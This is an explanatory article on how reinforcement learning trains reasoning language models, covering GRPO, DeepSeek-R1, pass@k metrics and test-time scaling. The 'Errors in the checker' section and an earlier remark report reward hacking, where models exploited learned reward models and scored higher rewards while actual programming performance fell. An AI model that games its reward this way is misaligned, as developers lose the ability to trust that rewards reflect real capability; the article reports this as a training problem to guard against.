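# Reasoning models: what reinforcement learning adds to language models, and how far the gains generalise

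## What a reasoning model is

A reasoning model is a large language model trained, usually with reinforcement learning, to write out extended reasoning before it answers. OpenAI brought the idea to a wide public with o1-preview in September 2024, and the main commercial model families now offer extended reasoning too. Reasoning models have made their clearest gains in mathematics, programming and science questions with definite answers. It is harder to establish how far those gains extend to other tasks, partly because "gain" can mean several different things.

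### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To write, it draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers first set these by pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually followed more probable.

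Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or just as easily another question, since lists of questions are common on the web. One base model that comes up often in this subject is DeepSeek-V3-Base, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that it has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a good deal of mathematics and code.

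Two further kinds of training make the pretrained model more useful. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example questions with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts instead of copying given answers. Each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the algorithm raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. For chat assistants, the reward has usually come from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human preferences between pairs of responses. For reasoning models, much of the reward comes from checking whether the final answer is right, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

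### One problem answered two ways

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the central idea with a school arithmetic problem. A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. How many does it have now? A model that answers at once gives 27, which is wrong, while one that first writes 23 − 20 = 3 and then 3 + 6 = 9 gives the correct answer, 9. The text between the question and the final answer is called the chain of thought.

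Writing out the steps should help because a standard language model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. To answer immediately, the model has to do both the subtraction and the addition in the computation behind one or two tokens. Writing the steps spreads the work over many tokens, and the intermediate result becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the rest.

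In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that extra tokens alone did little to improve accuracy. When they prompted models to print a row of dots before answering, one for each character of the equation the problem required, the models were about as accurate as with no reasoning. Asking for the reasoning after the answer did no better. For those models, then, both the content of the steps and their position before the answer mattered. The experiment used only prompting, so it does not show what a model might do with extra tokens after further training.

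A verifier is a program or model that judges whether an answer is correct. For the apples problem, it could be a few lines of code that compare the final number with 9 and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. For a programming task, the verifier can run the submitted code against a set of tests. Such a check takes little compute and is hard to dispute, but it doesn't assess the reasoning, so a chain of thought with two errors that cancel out earns the full reward. The problem appears to be small in simple arithmetic. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led LaMDA, a Google model, to correct answers, and found two that had reached them by coincidence.

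Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. On the apples problem, a step-by-step answer might take a few dozen tokens, while the immediate answer takes a couple. Hard problems can take far more. The later part of one DeepSeek training run allowed up to 65,536 tokens for a single attempt. A user can also use more test-time compute by having the model attempt the same problem many times and then choosing among the attempts.

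### Pass@1 and pass@k

A model draws its tokens at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore report success rates. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts.

For one problem the relation between them is simple. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence

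pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p = 2%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 100 attempts include at least one success about 87% of the time. A problem can therefore look too hard for the model at k = 1 and almost solved at k = 100, even though the model is the same.

The formula applies to each problem separately, and it gives wrong answers when applied to the average score on a benchmark. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@100 is about 87%. If it instead has a 4% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, its pass@1 is still 2%, but its pass@100 is only about 49%, because more attempts do not help where p is zero. Pass@k at large k therefore indicates the model's coverage, the range of problems it solves at least once within the allowed attempts, which pass@1 does not.

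Estimating pass@k takes some care as well. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, warn against measuring p from a limited sample and putting the result into the formula, which gives a biased estimate (too low, on average). They instead draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

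where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. They then average the result over the problems, having drawn 200 attempts at each.

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on 164 hand-written problems that called for short Python functions, and used unit tests to check whether each function worked. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. But a high pass@k is only useful if there is a way to tell which of the k attempts is right. Chen and colleagues also tried a version of Codex trained further on correct functions, and it solved 77.5% of the problems in at least one of a hundred samples. When they chose a single sample without using the tests, by taking the one with the highest average probability per token, it was correct for only 44.5% of the problems.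 A reliable verifier would make up that 33-point difference, but most questions that people ask a model don't have one.

### From trained verifiers to adjustable effort

The ingredients of reasoning models are older than the models. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems that take between two and eight steps to solve. Even the largest models did poorly on it. The team at OpenAI trained a second model, called a verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. They then generated 100 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest estimate. This raised accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Accuracy improved with more solutions up to about 400, then declined. The team attributed the decline to larger searches finding more wrong solutions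 that the verifier rated highly.

Two smaller findings in the same work bear on later disputes. First, written steps were already essential: a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its solution and 5.2% when the team trained it to give the answer directly. Second, as Cobbe and colleagues kept fine-tuning the model on the same examples, it became more likely to solve a problem in one attempt (pass@1) but less likely to solve it at least once in a hundred attempts (pass@k, with k = 100), because its solutions became less varied.

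Chain-of-thought prompting followed in January 2022 and required no training. Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples, each with its reasoning written out, in front of the question. This raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K. The method gave little or no improvement on one-step problems and helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Large models could evidently do better by writing out their reasoning than by answering immediately, so the obvious next step was to train them to do so.

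However, worked reasoning is expensive to collect from people. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) instead trained a model on reasoning it had written itself. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each question in a large set. A program discards every attempt with a wrong answer, and the researchers fine-tune the original model on the rest. The improved model then writes the attempts for the next round. On a test of common-sense questions, a model of 6 billion parameters reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

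STaR uses supervised fine-tuning, but Zelikman and colleagues point out that it approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Discarding the failed attempts has the same effect as multiplying them by zero. They also note that a problem the model never solves contributes nothing to training, so progress stalls once the model stops solving new ones. To address this, they showed the model the correct answer, had it write reasoning that led there, and then trained it on that reasoning as though there had been no hint. Any method that rewards only correct answers has a similar limitation, because when every attempt in a batch fails, there is no better attempt to reinforce.

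OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. It plots o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition, which rose with both the amount of reinforcement learning and the computation spent on each answer. Both plots show computation on a logarithmic scale, so steady improvement required repeatedly multiplying the computation. OpenAI gave almost no detail of the training and, citing competitive advantage among its reasons, showed users only a summary of the chain of thought. Outsiders could therefore measure o1's performance but not study how training produced it.

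DeepSeek changed that in January 2025 by publishing both a method and the resulting models. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and adherence to a set format, without giving it examples of reasoning to imitate. The main model, DeepSeek-R1, added several further stages of training. Researchers could now repeat the procedure on smaller models and vary one element at a time. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes an AI researcher as saying that almost all of 2025's work on reinforcement learning in language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". Since then, controlled experiments have mostly used small open models, while the most striking scores have come from frontier models whose training is largely secret.

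Since then, users have gained control over how much a model reasons. OpenAI offers developers a reasoning effort setting that ranges from "none" to "max", depending on the model. Anthropic has an effort setting that governs how many tokens its Claude models spend on a response, and FutureSearch lists a comparable control for Google's Gemini. According to Microsoft's documentation page *ReasoningEffort type*, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 does no reasoning by default, whereas earlier reasoning models in the series defaulted to medium effort and developers could not turn reasoning off.

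One set of parameters can now answer with or without a chain of thought, so "reasoning model" is a looser label than it was in 2024. This also makes models harder to compare. A benchmark score means little without the effort setting used to produce it, and a model with its reasoning switched off is still not a base model, because it keeps what it learned after pretraining.

### What "gain" can mean

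If a reasoning model scores 70% on a test where the model it was built from scores 40%, the difference raises three questions.

An experimenter could test whether the trained model gives better answers at equal length by holding both models to the same number of tokens. On the apples problem, both might write two lines of arithmetic, but the trained model might make fewer mistakes. Users would get this kind of improvement at no extra cost.

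To test whether one model makes better use of greater length than another, an experimenter gives both more room and measures how much each improves. One might fill the space with repetition, while the other checks its result or abandons an approach that has failed. Training curves alone cannot separate better use of length from improvement at equal length, because the two tend to occur together. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, accuracy and response length rose together. At step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 tokens, and Guo and colleagues report that both measures then jumped. The extra room must account for part of that jump, but the curve does not show how much.

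A model can improve on both earlier counts in mathematics without getting better at other kinds of task, such as drafting a letter. In the stage of DeepSeek-R1's development that concentrated on reasoning, its score on the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. The same stage had little effect on two tests of open-ended requests, where one score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2. When OpenAI asked people to compare anonymous responses from o1-preview and its predecessor GPT-4o, they preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

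## How reinforcement learning trains a model to reason

Reinforcement learning trains a model to reason by repeating a short cycle thousands of times. The model attempts a question several times, a program checks the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more probable. Much of the open research uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used to train R1-Zero and R1.

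### One training step

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a competition problem and two of them end in the right number. The checker gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. A reward of 1 says little on a problem the model nearly always solves, and a good deal on one it usually fails. GRPO therefore compares each reward with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

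Here A_i is the advantage of attempt i, r_i is its reward, G is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation. In the example, G is 8, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

The algorithm then changes the parameters to make each token of a correct attempt more probable where it appeared, and each token of a wrong attempt less probable. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the update does not identify which step led to the right answer.

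Each training step for R1-Zero used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts in total. To save time, DeepSeek had the model generate 8,192 attempts at once, enough for 16 successive updates. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the attempts, and the full GRPO objective has to account for that difference.

### The clipped objective

At each update the algorithm adjusts the parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over the questions:

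J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t [ min( ρ(i,t) A_i, clip(ρ(i,t), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D(i,t) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- o_i is attempt i, |o_i| is its length in tokens, and t counts through those tokens.
- ρ(i,t) is the probability that the current model gives to token t of attempt i, divided by the probability that the model gave it when writing the attempt. The ratio starts at 1.
- clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearer limit. The developer chooses ε.
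- D(i,t) estimates how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the weight of that penalty.

If ε = 0.2 and a token in a correct attempt had a probability of 10%, the objective increases as the probability rises to 12% and then stays flat, so the same batch gives no incentive to raise it further. For a token with the same starting probability in a wrong attempt, the objective stops increasing once the probability falls to 8%. Because the objective takes the minimum of the two terms, the limit applies only to changes in the intended direction. If an update makes a good token less probable, the next one can still correct it.

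Developers choose very different values of ε. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set it to 10, which allows a token's probability to rise elevenfold. It also removes the lower limit, since a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a low value stops many tokens from contributing to training, while a high one can make training unstable.

The penalty D(i,t) equals x − log x − 1, where x is the reference copy's probability for the token divided by the current model's. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise, and its average estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave the penalty a small weight (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its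 starting point over the whole run.

GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO uses the same clipping but needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partial attempt. This reward is hard to predict for long reasoning because the model may later revise what it has written. When DeepSeek compared the algorithms on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but nearly as well after tuning. GRPO's advantage is therefore mostly that it needs fewer computing resources and is easier to run.

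### Why the model must sometimes succeed

If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every difference from it is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage is zero. The group takes as much computation as any other but contains no information about which attempts to prefer.

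If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both right and wrong answers with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a group of 16 attempts is almost certain to include both correct and incorrect ones. If its chance of solving the problem is 1%, the probability of such a mixed group falls to about 15%, and at 0.1% it is under 2%. Increasing the group to 64 attempts, the number DeepSeek used in its 2024 work, raises the probability in the 1% case to about 47%, but takes four times as much computation. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, more attempts don't help, a limit Zelikman and colleagues had already encountered with STaR.

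The right difficulty for a training problem depends on the model and changes as it improves. On the MATH benchmark, which grades competition problems from level 1 to level 5, R1-Zero soon reached 90–95% on the three easiest levels, while its accuracy on level 5 rose from about 55% to 90% over the run. Training problems like the easy ones would have produced fewer and fewer groups of answers with both right and wrong ones. Developers therefore need harder problems, or a way to select suitable ones from those they have.

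Dynamic sampling, part of the GRPO variant that *DAPO* (2025) introduced, keeps uninformative groups out of the update. It discards groups in which every attempt has the same result and samples more questions until the batch is full. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that when every question gets the same number of attempts, the hardest questions are among those most likely to produce uniform groups, so training concentrates on questions of middling difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of attempts so that hard questions have a better chance of yielding a correct one.

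Another way is to make a hard problem temporarily easier. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model to break questions into simpler sub-questions. When a second model's average reward on a question fell below a threshold, they showed it the sub-questions, kept its correct solutions and trained it to produce those solutions without the sub-questions. Like the hints in STaR, the sub-questions help the model produce correct solutions to learn from. The method works only if the model can solve the problem once it has been broken up.

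### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, using a short template to tell the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. It gave equal weight to the rewards for a correct answer and for using the tags. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

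The company's reasoning data for reinforcement learning included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-competition problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The company left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine, so even within mathematics the method covered only problems that a program could mark.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during 10,400 training steps, with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favour longer responses. DeepSeek also counted words that suggest checking or reconsidering, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training.

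The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek describes the change as an "aha moment", but some of the increase may be because the maximum response length doubled at about the same time. It is also unclear how much of this behaviour was new. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model had seen a large amount of written reasoning, and that the web pages used in pretraining included many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

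### The stages that produced R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make a more usable model, DeepSeek alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The table gives the model's scores after each stage on the AIME, IFEval (which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (in which another model judges answers to open-ended requests).

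| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
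| R1 | Dev3 plus reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The solutions used to train Dev1 came largely from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept those with correct answers and had people and another model rewrite them in a more conversational style. Dev1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but did much worse at mathematics, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the dataset. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss in mathematics. It included an extra reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

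Next, DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem from the model it had just trained and kept only the correct ones. This gave it about 600,000 reasoning examples, and it added about 200,000 others on subjects such as writing, translation and factual questions. It then went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on all of these examples. The resulting model, Dev3, scored 78.1% on the AIME by learning to imitate solutions from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

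The last stage combined rewards from checking answers with scores from reward models. It added 25 points on AlpacaEval and less than 2 on the AIME, where the earlier stages had already produced most of the improvement.

### Distillation and direct training of small models

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller open models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, without reinforcement learning. Even the smallest scored 28.9% on the AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, a much larger model that does not use extended reasoning.

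DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could match a distilled one through reinforcement learning alone. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on the AIME, while the distilled version of the same base model scored 72.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the scores were 40.2% and 57.2%.

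The difference may arise partly because a distilled model has a target for every token, while reinforcement learning provides one number per attempt. It may also help that the student sees solutions to problems it might never have solved by itself. But the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. It supports distillation as the way to improve a small model with less compute once a strong one exists, and offers little evidence about how to produce the strong one. DeepSeek concludes that further advances may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

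Applying reinforcement learning directly to small models also worked, but less well. DeepSeek ran about 10,000 updates on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1, so it was unlikely to have been trained on the output of reasoning models. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning had brought the 671-billion-parameter model to 77.9%. The base models differ in more than size, but experiments on small models could easily understate how much the same training improves a large one.

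### Biases in GRPO and two repairs

GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by the attempt's length. If two wrong attempts both have an advantage of −0.58, but one is 500 tokens long and the other 10,000, the penalty per token is 20 times smaller for the longer one. Among correct attempts, the shorter ones are reinforced more strongly per token. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a related training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect attempts than when it used only correct ones, which suggests that the incorrect attempts contribute to the increase in length.

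*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this bias can make incorrect responses progressively longer. Its corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes the bias and uses tokens more efficiently. The bias may therefore explain some of the increase in R1-Zero's response length, which is usually taken as a sign of better reasoning. It is unclear how far the bias affected that run, because the division by length appears in DeepSeek's 2024 formula but not in the simplified one printed in the R1 paper.

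Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation. That division doubles the advantages in a group where half the attempts are correct, but triples them where only one in eight is correct or only one in eight is wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls this a fault because it favours very easy and very hard questions over those in the middle, which the guide describes as the most informative.

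Some researchers want to reduce the weight on hard questions, but *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) deliberately amplifies the advantage of rare correct answers to them. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because dividing by the standard deviation amplifies rare mistakes on easy questions as much as rare successes on hard ones, and a developer could reasonably want to amplify only the successes.

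DAPO corrects for length differently. It gives every token in a group equal weight, so a long attempt counts for more in total than a short one. It also changes the reward for attempts that reach the length limit, because cutting off sound reasoning before the answer can make the reward noisy. Its other changes mainly address a loss of variety in the model's output.

### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99-to-1 choice has about 0.08 bits. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because it can reinforce only what the model has sampled, and when an approach succeeds, the model becomes more likely to use it again.

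In entropy collapse, the model settles on a narrow set of responses too early. Its attempts at a question become more alike, so a group of attempts is more often all right or all wrong, and the training signal fades. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this collapse among the problems of basic GRPO that led to DAPO. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar narrowing in supervised fine-tuning, where it lowered pass@k.

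Clipping contributes to the problem. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before its gradient disappears, while one at 90% can rise to 100% without being clipped. DAPO therefore uses a separate, higher upper limit. A common setting is 0.2 for the lower ε and 0.28 for the upper. The difference compounds over repeated updates. After ten rounds at the limit, a 1% token would reach about 6% with an upper ε of 0.2 and 12% with 0.28. DAPO also drops the penalty for moving away from the reference copy, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does the same to encourage exploration.

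These measures preserve variety among responses the model already produces with some frequency. They don't supply an approach that it never samples.

### Credit spread over thousands of tokens

A model might write a correct answer of 10,000 tokens in which it follows a mistaken idea for 3,000 tokens, then identifies the error and starts again. GRPO would raise the probability of the mistaken idea as much as that of the correction. The method can still work because it averages over many attempts. If the mistake appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones, its net advantage is negative. However, separating useful steps from incidental ones this way takes many samples.

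The problem matters more because some tokens are more important than others. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that a small number of pivotal tokens often decide the result. Its method compares the model in training with a version that has already been through reinforcement learning, and replaces tokens at points where the two differ sharply. This concentrates the replacements on a few decisions, but it requires a complete earlier training run.

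A more direct solution is to score each reasoning step. DeepSeek tried this in 2024 with a learned reward model, basing each token's advantage on the scores of the steps that followed. For R1-Zero, it went back to checking only the final answer, because that signal, though less precise, would be harder for the model to exploit.

### Errors in the checker

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever the checker accepts, including answers it should have rejected. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns high rewards by exploiting the checker's faults. DeepSeek observed reward hacking when it used a learned model to reward helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on programming-competition problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

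Checks based on fixed rules are harder to exploit, but they can still reward the wrong thing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, eight blind guesses will include two correct answers on average. Two correct answers out of eight give the same rewards as in the worked example, and GRPO would reinforce whatever reasoning came before the lucky guesses. Similarly, a program can pass tests that don't cover the case it gets wrong.

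Better checks reduce the problem. When DeepSeek assembled programming problems for R1's first supervised stage, it had a model write candidate tests, used correct programs to remove invalid tests, and kept those that caught faults in programs known to be incorrect. This helps the checker catch mistakes that people have already made, but a model in training may find others that it misses.

### What is public about frontier training

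DeepSeek published R1's method and weights. It also let outside scientists examine its models for publication in Nature, which Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* calls "a rarity for an AI company".

Developers of closed frontier models generally do not publish enough about their algorithms, task mix, checkers and reinforcement learning compute for outsiders to reconstruct the training. Experiments on GRPO's variants often use much smaller models. *Learning from Hard Prompts* and *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning*, for example, both train models of 8 billion parameters or fewer on the same 17,000 mathematics problems. Frontier developers may have run into the same length bias and entropy collapse, or replaced the parts of the algorithm that cause them.

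## How a model uses extra computation when it answers

A trained model can use more computation to answer a question without changing its parameters. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this test-time scaling and distinguishes it from test-time learning, in which the system changes its own state as it works and keeps the change. The table lists four ways of scaling, which developers often combine. The last uses a harness, the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and repeated calls.

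| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer chain of thought | The question and a limit on length | One line of reasoning and one answer | The maximum length, and whether the extra tokens make progress |
| Independent attempts | The same question, n times | n candidate answers, from which a rule picks one | How often the model is right at all, and how well the rule picks |
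| Search guided by a verifier | The question, and a model that scores partial solutions | Solutions whose steps scored well | Errors in the scores |
| Repeated calls in a harness | A task, tools, and notes from earlier calls | An answer, or changes to files | Mistakes that carry over between calls, and the quality of the tools' feedback |

### Why written steps help

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can process many positions in the text at once, but it needs the output of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before it produces a token.

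Suppose someone shuffles five cups hundreds of times and a model must give the final order. Each shuffle acts on the arrangement left by the previous one. A model that answers immediately has to work through the whole sequence within its layers. If it writes down the arrangement after every shuffle, it can work out each new arrangement from the previous one and a single shuffle. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer can solve the mathematical version of this puzzle if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the number of shuffles.

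Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give a more general result. It depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n:

- With no steps, a transformer can solve only problems in a small class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input is.
- With a number of steps proportional to log n, it gains little at most. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem that such a short chain would help with.
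- With a number proportional to n, it can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in.
- With a number that grows as a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, it can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The tokens record what the machine did, and the transformer uses them to reconstruct the machine's current state and the contents of its memory.

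The result depends on several assumptions. The precision of the transformer's arithmetic grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The constructions use a slightly more flexible version of the usual normalisation between layers, and an idealised form of attention (the operation that combines information from earlier tokens) that spreads its weight equally over the positions it selects and excludes the current one. The claim that direct answers fall short also depends on standard but unproved conjectures in complexity theory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

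The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. The required reasoning can also be impractically long. If the model needs n² steps, an input of 10,000 tokens would require 100 million tokens of reasoning.

### One longer chain of thought

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested a way to control how long a model reasons. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Their software shortened the reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it, and lengthened it by suppressing that marker and adding the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the added "Wait" it recounted and found three.

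Extending the reasoning raised the number of problems the model solved on the 2024 AIME from 15 of 30 (50.0%) to 17 (56.7%). On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.0%. The improvement on the AIME levelled off after six extensions, and suppressing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues that the rising curve in *s1* comes mainly, and perhaps entirely, from cutting the reasoning short. A model does badly when it is interrupted halfway through a problem, so a graph that includes interrupted attempts slopes upwards even if extending the reasoning adds little. The gain of two AIME problems is small enough to fit this explanation.

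Muennighoff and colleagues also compared s1 with the original Qwen model, which made up to 64 attempts at each problem and returned its most common answer. The original model never matched s1, and they took this as evidence that reasoning in sequence works better than making attempts in parallel. However, s1 had also received extra training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how it used its computation.

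Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. They trained it to revise its own wrong answers, then compared a series of revisions with an equal number of separate answers from the same model. Revising did slightly better. Revisions alone worked best on easy questions, while a mixture of revisions and fresh starts often worked better on hard ones, presumably because revising a solution tends to preserve its basic approach.

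Revision can also make a correct answer wrong. Snell and colleagues found that the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into incorrect ones at the next revision, so they chose among all the answers in a series instead of taking the last. Longer reasoning can lower a reasoning model's accuracy too.

### Many attempts and the problem of choosing

Suppose 30% of a model's attempts at a problem give the right answer, 40% give the same wrong answer, and the other 30% give various other wrong answers. The chance that at least one of 10 attempts is right is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. With 20 attempts it is 99.9%.

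Majority voting, which returns the most common answer, becomes less accurate with more attempts when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If each attempt has a 30% chance of giving the right answer and a 40% chance of giving a particular wrong one, the right answer wins a vote over 100 attempts only about 10% of the time, compared with 30% accuracy for a single attempt. With 1,000 attempts, it wins well below 0.1% of the time. A reliable verifier would select the right answer if any attempt produced it, however often the wrong one appeared, so ten attempts would be enough for 97% accuracy.

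Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one, even if it appears in fewer than half the attempts. Voting raised R1-Zero's score on AIME, so this was evidently true of many of the problems the model sometimes got wrong.

In best-of-n sampling, a verifier or reward model scores n attempts and the system returns the one with the highest score. A common variant adds up the scores of all attempts that reach the same answer. Either method can favour a rare correct answer over a common wrong one, but only if the scores are good. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, make 10,000 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried selecting answers by voting, best-of-n and the variant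 that combines the two, but the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

The problems that need the most attempts also need the most accurate verifier, because few of the attempts are correct. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of incorrect ones. If 30% of the attempts are correct, about 90% of those it accepts will be correct. If only 1% are correct, the figure falls to about 17%, and generating more attempts doesn't change it.

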